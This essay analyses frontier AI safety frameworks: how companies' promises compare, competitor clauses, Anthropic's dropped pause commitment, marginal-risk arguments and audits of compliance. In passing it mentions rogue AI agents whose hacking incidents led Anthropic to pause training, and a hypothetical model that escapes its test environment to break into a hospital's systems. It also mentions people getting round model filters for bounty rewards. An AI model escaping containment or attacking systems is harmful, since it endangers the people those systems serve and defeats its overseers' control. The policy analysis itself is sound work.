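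Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies need to adopt existing governance practices but may need to invent new methods of risk analysis. Banks and airlines have had risk committees and auditors for decades, so an AI company could copy them now. Nobody has yet worked out how to turn a model's test results into a probability of catastrophe, so even the best company has little for its peers to copy in that area.

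The reading is plausible, but companies may also have such bodies and leave them out of their frameworks. Microsoft and Amazon score only 25% and 21% on governance, but they are large, established corporations, and at least one of them probably has more internal oversight than its score suggests.

The practices that set the peer ceiling could help a plaintiff, as the tugs that carried radios did in Judge Hand's case. The plaintiff could point to G42's committee or NVIDIA's promise of regular safety drills and ask why the defendant had neither.

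The 54% should be treated with some caution. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that led in model capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A company with less dangerous models can more easily make ambitious promises, because it may never have to carry them out. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which received several of the top scores. And taking the highest of twelve scores on every criterion tends to select lenient ones. Because the scale jumps from 25% to 50% to 75%, one lenient score can raise the top score for a criterion by 25 points.

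The scores also don't measure whether a practice works. A company can score well for defining a threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model in time, for hiring auditors who know little about AI, or for making a promise it then ignores. The researchers say closing the gap could substantially improve safety. This assumes that better frameworks go with lower risk, which their study doesn't test.

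### Gaps that all twelve share

The frameworks also leave out many of the same things. METR's table lists only common elements, so it doesn't show these omissions. None of the companies commits to a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody has thought of yet. Nine score zero on this, and the other three score at most 10%. No company sets a firm numerical target for its safeguards against misuse, such as letting through fewer than 1% of attempts to trick the model. All twelve score zero on promising to let outside testers write up their findings without interference.

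Shared gaps like these protect a company in court better than shared headings do, but not completely. OpenAI's first framework included a workstream for finding new categories of risk, and Stelling and colleagues note that this kind of commitment has since disappeared. A plaintiff could use the old framework to argue that the precaution was feasible and that OpenAI had thought of it.

Two companies revised their frameworks while the study was under way, and in several places their promises became vaguer. In its draft of February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. In the final version, in August, it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind's second version named three internal councils that helped oversee risk. Its third, in September 2025, referred instead to an "appropriate governance function". The company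 also removed a numerical example from one of its thresholds, that of a model that could double the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024.

Revisions like these make frameworks more alike, because frameworks that refer only to an "appropriate" body read much the same. They came out within weeks of California's SB 53 becoming law, so the companies may have wanted to avoid promises they could be fined for breaking. They may also have found the earlier wording impractical. Outsiders can't tell which, because neither company published a list of changes with reasons. In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its promise to pause on its own.

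That revision also makes Anthropic's 34% score out of date, because the score is for version 2.2 of the policy. It is best read as a measure of what Anthropic promised in 2025. The scores for Google DeepMind and Meta are out of date too.

### Newer grades and older standards

The Future of Life Institute assessed companies' frameworks more recently, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its reviewers, drawn from a panel of seven experts, graded the frameworks against absolute standards and chose how much weight to give each part.

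| Company | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | C− |
| xAI | D |
| Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | D− |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

xAI's published framework earned it a grade just one step above those of Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which have published none. The reviewers gave those two a little credit for having dedicated safety teams. They evidently saw little value in a framework as such. They found no clear decision-maker or oversight body in xAI's, and called its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

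The main gaps of 2025 remained after several companies had updated their frameworks. The reviewers wanted the stronger frameworks to include more measurable thresholds and more independent oversight, and they objected that OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisers. They also criticised the leading companies for weakening promises to pause, in some cases with competitors in mind.

This confirmation is weaker than it looks because the institute used SaferAI's criteria and drew on its evidence, although the institute's own reviewers chose the grades. The rankings also depend on the method. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study but lower in the institute's assessment. AI Lab Watch, a website that judged companies' safety work more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

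In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five of the most established frameworks with general international standards for managing risk and one for medical devices. They too found that frameworks increasingly share a high-level structure but differ in their terms, processes and implementation.

Their main criticism concerns the thresholds. Aviation's accepted limit is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. AI companies mostly define a threshold by describing a bad scenario in words. They rarely explain why they chose that threshold or connect it to how likely and how severe the harm would be, so it is unclear whether thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons represent the same amount of risk, even within one company. The standards also call for a procedure for identifying risks,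 while most AI companies start from a fixed list.

In some respects, AI companies' practices go further than the general standards. Some companies run quick screening tests that trigger deeper ones when they find warning signs, and OpenAI provides for outsiders to attack its safeguards. The standards rarely mention either practice. Standards bodies also review their documents only every few years, too slowly for a technology that changes every few months. An AI company could therefore have good reasons to depart from the habits of older industries, and a low score on criteria taken from those industries isn't proof of carelessness.

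Three SaferAI employees co-wrote this comparison. So the three critical assessments overlap in staff, criteria or evidence, and their agreement would be more persuasive if they overlapped less. The more favorable count came from METR, which helped invent what it was counting.

### Which explanation fits

Many of the headings probably came from outside bodies. METR introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, before any company had one, and now publishes example drafts and offers to help developers considering one. Companies that signed the same Seoul commitments and start from the same examples will produce similar tables of contents whether or not they care about safety. But the commitments had limited force. They called for thresholds, yet METR finds no capability thresholds in the frameworks of three signatories, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

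Companies' scores for the security of model weights range from 0 to 74%, even though protecting valuable data from thieves is a long-established practice. If the companies had converged because they had all learned what works, their promises should be most alike where knowledge is oldest, and they aren't. Vague thresholds are understandable in a young field, but having no internal audit is harder to excuse. Differences between the companies explain some of the remaining variation. Anthropic does little besides AI, while Amazon and Microsoft have to fit it into much larger corporations, so they may need different committees. A developer with weaker models may also need fewer precautions.

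If companies conform to protect themselves from blame, their frameworks should look similar in outline but commit them to little. The grading broadly found this. Every framework covers accountability and updates, but METR counts these as covered even when a company only states an intention. Fewer frameworks include a promise to halt development, which could be very expensive. However, securing model weights is also expensive, and eleven companies include it.

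The missing committees are harder to explain as copying to avoid blame. A risk officer and a board committee cost little compared with a delayed launch, and visible structures like these have impressed judges in discrimination cases. A company that copied its peers purely for protection would have adopted them by now, but most haven't. Legal caution about making firm promises explains the pattern better than copying does, though ordinary lack of effort would produce much the same documents.

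An AI company that defends itself by citing common practice can show that, like most of its rivals, it has a framework and some safeguards. But although the frameworks have matching headings, they don't agree on how dangerous a model has to be before a company stops. In a dispute over that question, the company can't claim to have followed common practice, because there is none.

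## Promises that depend on what competitors do

Some frontier safety frameworks contain competitor clauses, which allow or require a company to change its safeguards based on what other developers do. These clauses can lower safeguards across the industry if they let companies drop towards the level of the weakest developer, or raise them if they require companies to match the best. OpenAI's clause lets it lower its safeguards under certain conditions. Anthropic's clauses now push its safeguards up, but from a lower starting level than before, and they require a delay only in situations that are unlikely in a close race.

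### How the exceptions grew

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, had a narrow exception that let the company loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, quote the policy's example of a clearly bad actor "scaling in so reckless a manner" that a global catastrophe was likely unless somebody stopped it. An ordinary competitor with mediocre safeguards would not have justified using the exception.

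The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception in a footnote. Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" protections. The other developer no longer had to be malicious or reckless. If Anthropic did lower its safeguards, it would also invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate. As late as the May 2025 version, the policy's opening lines still described it as Anthropic's "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Many readers took those lines as the promise and overlooked the footnote.

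OpenAI was more open about its exception. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) announced that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI set itself four conditions: it would first rigorously confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

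Outsiders can easily check whether OpenAI has made a public acknowledgement. The other conditions depend largely on OpenAI's own judgement, and "more protective" could mean only slightly more protective. The clause drew criticism within a day, and Fortune (2025) asked Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, for comment. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but on 1 September OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 version.

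Until the third version of its policy, in February 2026, Anthropic started with demanding safeguards for future models and could lower them if rivals lagged. It now starts with more modest safeguards and adds to them if rivals do the same, or if it has a clear lead. For example, Anthropic used to require that once its models became capable enough, its security be strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing their weights. That is now a recommendation to the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. It still promises unconditionally to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, which include filters, access controls and security measures. Anthropic has since revised the policy four times without changing this structure, and its policy page listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026.

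A framework can also take competitors into account without a separate clause. Google DeepMind says its framework needs similar protection elsewhere to work well, but this doesn't by itself permit the company to do less. Meta's "uniquely enable" condition went further, because once a rival had released an equally helpful model, Meta could skip the extra safeguards without announcing an adjustment.

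### When Anthropic has to delay

Anthropic's commitments about competitors are in Appendix A of its policy. They cover three situations, and the company is required to delay a model in only two of them.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Is delay required? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
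| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of that kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better measure, which Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

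A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. This happens if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also happens if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice its normal rate, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely. At that rate, one year brings two years' progress, so if a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by 9, a year at double the rate would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81.

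Anthropic is now at or near this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had crossed it by mid-July. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). So Anthropic may not have a highly capable model yet, but the commitments also apply to one that it "will imminently develop".

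Even with such a model, Anthropic may never have to delay. The rule for a leader applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The rule for a careful industry requires strong evidence about every competitor with a comparable model, so a single careless or secretive one is enough to keep it from applying. Neither rule requires a delay in a close race where at least one rival's safeguards are weak or unknown, although that kind of race is dangerous and looks a lot like the present one.

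Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't know which situation it is in. In April 2026, it also clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, and its current policy adds that it would strongly consider doing so. That leaves the decision to the company, so outsiders couldn't accuse it of breaking a promise if it didn't pause.

### Three companies under two rules

Suppose three companies, Ash, Birch and Cedar, plan safeguards that rate 9, 7 and 5 out of 10. Under a downward rule, each company may lower its safeguards to 0.1 points above those of its weakest rival. Cedar is the weakest rival of both Ash and Birch, so each may drop to 5.1. Cedar has no weaker rival, so it stays at 5.

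Under an upward rule, each company must adopt any better measure a rival has, if it can do so at comparable cost. If such measures account for half of the gap between each company and Ash, Birch rises to 8 and Cedar to 7.

| | Planned | Downward rule, fully used | Upward rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 9 | 5.1 | 9 |
| Birch | 7 | 5.1 | 8 |
| Cedar | 5 | 5.0 | 7 |
| Average | 7 | about 5.1 | 8 |

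Companies copy one another under both rules, but the average falls by almost two points under the downward rule and rises by a point under the other. Under the downward rule, Cedar effectively sets the level for everybody. If it cut its safeguards to 3, the others could follow it to 3.1, and a law that forced it up to 7 would keep the other two at 7 or above.

OpenAI's clause resembles the downward rule, but it only permits Ash to cut its safeguards, and Ash might choose not to. Ash may want to protect its reputation, or its staff may believe in the stronger safeguards. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could also prevent a cut, if the company estimates the risk honestly.

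Anthropic's commitment to adopt better measures resembles the upward rule. It is useful, but only for measures that a company can see and afford, and developers keep many security measures secret. It also depends on some company adopting a better measure first. Suppose Ash reacts to the upward rule by planning safeguards of 7 instead of 9, expecting to add more if rivals do. Birch then has nothing better to copy, Cedar rises only to 6, and the average is about 6.7, lower than under the three companies' original plans.

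Anthropic's reorganisation of its policy carries that risk. Williams and Freund stress that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place. But the stronger safeguards it once planned for future models now depend more on what its rivals do.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Anthropic's main argument is that a pause might make everyone safer if all developers joined it, but do harm if only one did. If a careful company stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic concedes that this had not happened when it wrote the policy, but it thought the scenario likely enough to prepare for.

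A company that stops alone makes the world less safe only if continuing would have reduced its rivals' risk by more than its own models add. Suppose rivals' models carry a 4% chance of catastrophe and the company's own would add 1 percentage point. If its research and example reduce the rivals' risk to 2.5%, the total is 3.5% when it continues and 4% when it stops. If they reduce it only to 3.5%, the total is 4.5% when it continues, so stopping is safer. Nobody has measured this influence, and a company that makes its money from new models has a reason to overestimate its own.

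The second argument is that rigid thresholds discourage honesty. If crossing a threshold means an expensive pause, the people who run the tests have a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. Anthropic also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still inconclusive, and more powerful models had arrived by the time it finished.

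In that case, though, Anthropic adopted the stronger safeguards as a precaution. The old policy worked despite the uncertainty, at a level where safeguards were practical. The company worries about later levels, where one developer may be unable to do enough. According to RAND, a research organisation, security that could withstand the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible" and will probably need government help. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the later safeguards loosely, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

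Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, acknowledged that the biggest change was moving away from the implied promise to pause. Williams and Freund, who write for GovAI, at first disliked the change but came to view it more favourably. They reason that Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception for competitors, or dropped it and explained why. They think using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that it was adding little risk even if that was false, so they prefer that it dropped the promise openly. They also value the new risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and which cover some models used only inside the company.

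### What the promise was worth

The old promise made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards. Keeping it would also have shown governments that the company believed its warnings enough to give up revenue, which would have been hard to ignore. Williams and Freund doubt that a report that describes the risk as unacceptably high but justifies the release anyway would have the same effect. They also fear that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

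Another of their criticisms is harder for Anthropic to answer. A collective action problem can explain why a company won't promise a long pause on its own, but not why it can't promise a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or a board vote before it releases models above a certain capability. Such promises would be a relatively small burden and would make sense whatever rivals did.

They also argued that a company that blames a lack of coordination should work harder for regulation. Karnofsky did not think sufficient regulation looked likely. Anthropic has since done more to support regulation. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a federal law that would include outside testing and limits on how fast AI can speed up its own development.

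OpenAI agrees that decisions about the pace of innovation should not be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but it wants governments to lead. A shared limit would need a way to detect companies that break it. In June, Anthropic argued that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that a company that secretly continued while others paused could take the lead (Quartz, 2026).

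### Companies that stopped anyway

Both leading companies slowed down on their own during 2026, which is evidence against the strongest version of the collective action argument. OpenAI restricted its work on Astra in August. Anthropic could have used this to get ahead, and it announced that month that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But about two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents.

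On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident had prompted the decision, and that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Investors didn't seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence of that, especially after a weekend of rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

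These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a few weeks without losing its lead. A company that is three months ahead can give up six weeks and still be ahead. But the pauses don't show that a company could stop for two years, which it might have to do if it promised to wait for safeguards that nobody has invented.

Anthropic's pause also raises doubts about how much a written promise matters. Williams and Freund had thought the company unlikely to pause even under its old policy, yet it paused after dropping the promise. It was under heavy public pressure by the autumn, when more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day it went public. Such pressure may not last, and a written promise is most useful when there is no public scrutiny.

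Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's October filing to investors to mean that it would not slow the frontier alone, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The November delay went further. But Anthropic's plans for a waiting period suggest that it will do much less alone than it wants all developers to do. Amodei proposes that all developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one, while Anthropic will try waiting 14 days.

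### Marginal risk when every company uses it

OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's collective action argument both rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, including rivals' models. This can be a sensible measure for a single company. If a dangerous recipe is already widely published, a chatbot that refuses to repeat it prevents very little harm.

Marginal risk can fail as a measure when all the companies use it. Suppose three equally capable chatbots could each help someone plan an attack. The chance of an attack is 3% a year if at least one chatbot has no safeguard, because attackers will find it, and 0.5% if all three have one. If none has one, each company can truthfully report that adding a safeguard alone would not change the risk, so its marginal risk is zero. The three reported risks add up to zero, but together the companies are responsible for 2.5 percentage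 points of risk a year.

If two of the companies did add safeguards, the third would be responsible for the whole 2.5 points, even though its own model hadn't changed. A company that judges itself by marginal risk therefore has a reason to let others go first, and if they all wait, none of them will add safeguards.

Marginal risk, meaning the risk a company adds to what other developers already create, is a better standard for accidents than for misuse. A model that escapes its test environment and breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage however careless other developers are. If three companies each have an independent 1% chance of such an accident, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, and each company's marginal risk is close to 1%. So a rival's weak safeguards are a poor excuse for relaxing controls against accidents. They are a better excuse for relaxing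 controls against misuse, but only if the rival's model is as capable as the company's own and as easy for attackers to get.

A fixed point of comparison avoids part of the problem. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons uses a 2021 baseline, and Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of such weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's latest release doesn't change either comparison. But OpenAI's competitor clause still lets it consider that release when it later decides how strong the safeguards must be.

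An estimate of marginal risk usually also assumes that rivals won't react. Amodei's account of the industry contradicts this. He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He calls such effects "very strong". If he is right, rivals would probably also notice when Anthropic weakened a practice, and some would follow. The total increase in risk would then include the extra risk from their models.

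Anthropic's policy provides some protection against misuse of the marginal-risk argument. The company must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the industry's total. If the industry's risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish a comparison with competitors, explain how this affected its decision, and describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must both approve the report. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use competitors as an excuse without disclosing it. But Anthropic decides whether the conditions apply, and the policy doesn't set a level of total risk at which the argument stops being acceptable.

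In court, a company may get little protection from arguing that a rival would have caused the harm anyway. When two people carelessly start separate fires, either of which would have burned down a house, American courts generally hold both liable, although each could truthfully make the same argument. A competitor clause may protect a company better against a regulator. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but a developer that lowers its safeguards as a clause in that framework allows hasn't broken it.

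## Whether companies did what their frameworks say

The leading AI companies have kept some expensive safety promises. They have also narrowed a promise days before it applied, and they have mostly checked their own compliance. The documented cases are too few to show whether a typical company follows its framework, but they show that a company can weaken a promise without breaking it.

### How to audit a promise

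Companies revise their frameworks often, so an audit starts with the wording in force when the promise was due. The auditor then works out what the company would have to give up to keep the promise, what it actually did, and who checked.

Suppose a landlord promises that an engineer will inspect the boiler every year. If no engineer comes within twelve months, the landlord has broken the promise. But in the eleventh month, the landlord could send the tenants a new lease that promises an inspection every two years. The landlord would then avoid a breach while the tenants got half as many inspections, and anyone who read only the new lease would think the landlord had a perfect record.

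Keeping an easy promise is weak evidence of care. A landlord who replaces an old boiler has given better evidence than one who puts up a warning sticker. It also matters who checks the work. An engineer's certificate is stronger evidence than the landlord's word, but it becomes weaker if the landlord can black out parts of it before the tenants see it.

Anthropic audited itself in October 2024, a year after its first policy took effect, and reported that its latest tests had come three days after a three-month deadline. Some tests had also left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The delay was trivial, but the weak tests could have missed a dangerous ability. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It began to track such gaps and extended the testing interval to six months so that staff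 would not have to rush. The longer interval may have improved the tests, but it also means that a test five months after the last one, which would have been two months late under the old rule, is now on time.

Outsiders know about these lapses because Anthropic disclosed them. A simple count of admitted breaches would therefore favour companies that admit nothing.

### Stronger safeguards and a narrower standard

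Anthropic's old policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). When a model reached certain capability thresholds, the company had to move up to ASL-3, which had one standard for preventing misuse and another for preventing theft of the model's weights. Anthropic activated both standards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, although it was not sure the model had crossed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

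Anthropic had described its plans for preventing misuse seven months earlier. It intended to control who got access, filter requests and answers in real time, monitor conversations afterwards, and respond quickly when somebody got round the filters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists broadly the same protections, and the company promises to keep them at least as strong. Trusted users can get exemptions from the filters, which suggests that the filters obstruct some legitimate research and so cost Anthropic some business. On this evidence, Anthropic was still keeping its promise about misuse more than a year later.

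On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed its promise about theft by amending a footnote on insiders, meaning people who already have access to the company's systems. The security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The amended version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. The old standard apparently required protection against a skilled engineer who planned to steal the weights and sell them, but the new one did not.

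Anthropic called this a minor revision. The change withdrew the company's assurance that its protections would be good enough against these people. It did not necessarily remove any protection, since Anthropic's 2024 plans included a programme against insider threats and a rule that several people must authorise access to the weights. If Anthropic doubted that its protections would be good enough, changing the standard was more honest than claiming to meet it. But the old wording would have obliged it to respond to that doubt by improving its security or holding back the model, and the amendment removed that obligation. Outsiders can try to trick the filters, and hundreds have done so for rewards, but only Anthropic knows whether its security would have met the wider standard.

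### Promises to governments

Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had not published a frontier safety framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, according to METR. The Future of Life Institute found that two of them, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had none in June 2026.

Writing a framework is easy compared with running tests or delaying a model, and smaller developers such as Naver and Cohere managed it. A company that conforms mainly to avoid blame would likely keep its easy, visible promises first, so blame avoidance doesn't explain the missing frameworks well. Perhaps the companies without frameworks expected little blame. Nobody could fine them for breaking the promise, and the press covers them less than it covers OpenAI or Anthropic.

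Sixteen companies had earlier made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, most of them in 2023. These included testing models before release, protecting the weights and studying risks to society. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. They searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024, using an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. Each company got one point for every indicator its documents showed it had met.

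The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, and Apple came last with four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. The companies did worst on their commitment to protect model weights, where they averaged 17%. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on it.

A zero means only that the researchers found too little public evidence. The companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments, and they have good reason not to disclose how they protect their weights. Some signatories also build few models of their own, so they had few weights to protect. The scores could also be too high, because a company could earn a point by describing a practice that its staff ignore.

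The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, since a company that tested its models in 2024 may have done the same before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success, and that companies report what they did, for example six months after signing. Without such reports, researchers who read hundreds of documents could learn little about several of the promises.

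### What METR saw inside Anthropic

In 2026 METR got a much closer look at one company, Anthropic, when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. About two and a half full-time people worked on the study for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined staff surveys, headcount, the computing power used for training, and test scores for unreleased models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to those models.

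METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The exact figure depends on the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's index of test scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
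| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Scores that include other developers' models | 1.4 times |

All these figures come from tasks with clear answers, so they may not reflect progress on messier work. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, only about a fifth of the increase would have happened without AI's help, so Anthropic's pace would have risen to about 1.2 times the earlier rate.

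Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI-driven research at double the normal rate of progress. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in a private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

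The public wording was accurate for that indicator, but 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in such measurements. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. A legislator who read the August report would have had little reason to think the company might already have crossed the threshold.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at both organisations also leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then. In November, however, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have crossed it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

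Readers can't settle the question themselves. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its rivals speed up. This is a reasonable safety concern, because a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace could help others do the same. A company would also have commercial reasons to hide such an account from competitors.

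The public therefore depends on METR's judgement, and METR has shown some independence. It took no payment for the assessment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey was too small and too loosely framed to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic still gave METR access three months later.

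There are also reasons for caution. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have been useful evidence of the resources Anthropic puts into keeping its promises, because the use of computing power is harder to fake than a mission statement.

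### What Anthropic did at its threshold

Zinner compared three versions of the amended documents for Anthropic's stock market listing, which show the company's position shifting over two weeks. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold and deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

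Investors can sue companies that mislead them, so Anthropic had a strong reason to be candid in its securities filings. That may be why outsiders learned about the threshold from a filing before they learned about it from a safety page. But companies also fill such filings with warnings to protect themselves, so the filing doesn't prove that Anthropic was being more careful about safety.

Anthropic changed the threshold before meeting it. In February, the company compared its progress with the pace of 2018 to 2024. By July, it compared its progress with the fastest extended progress it had seen without much help from AI, and with the pace it would otherwise expect. Those baselines are probably harder to double. Unlike the footnote about insiders, this change did not let Anthropic avoid any obligations, because the company declared the threshold met anyway.

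The policy doesn't require a pause at this point. Anthropic instead plans to run ambitious security projects, keep logs of all critical AI development, and have AI systems search them for threats from people or other AI systems. It also plans to examine its models' tendencies more systematically and to publish reports reviewed by at least one outside expert.

Anthropic also planned to become better at finding ways around its own filters than all the participants in its reward programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with reward programmes that ran from April to September. The goal was specific and difficult, and Anthropic had given itself only moderate odds of reaching it. But Anthropic also designed the comparison and graded the result.

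On 30 November, Amodei announced a six-week delay in training, which Anthropic may extend if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by January. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Taking that many people off a company's main product is expensive. Neither Nolan nor Lotz reports that the threshold prompted the delay, but a connection is plausible because the delay's stated aims match what the policy calls for at that level.

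Press accounts differed on what Anthropic had stopped. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in general releases. Delaying training does much more against a danger that arises inside the company, because a company that delays only the release can still use the finished model to speed up its own research. To check the six-week delay, outsiders would need to know when Anthropic had originally planned to start. The outside evaluators who, as Amodei writes, have begun working inside the company might be able to find out.

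### How the promises fared

Together with OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026, the cases look like this:

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | What happened | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: test models every three months | Staff time | Three days late in 2024, then changed to six months | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 protections against misuse | Computing power and some lost business | Kept as a precaution | Mostly Anthropic, though outsiders can attack the filters |
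| Anthropic: ASL-3 security against most insiders | Probably high | Narrowed eight days before it applied | Nobody outside, though the change is public |
| Seoul signatories: publish a framework | Low | 12 of 20 had done so by December 2025 | Anyone who looks |
| White House signatories: eight commitments | Varied | Public evidence for 53% of indicators on average | Outside researchers, from company documents |
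| OpenAI: safeguards while developing a Critical model | Paused work and extra computing power | Kept, by its own account | OpenAI |
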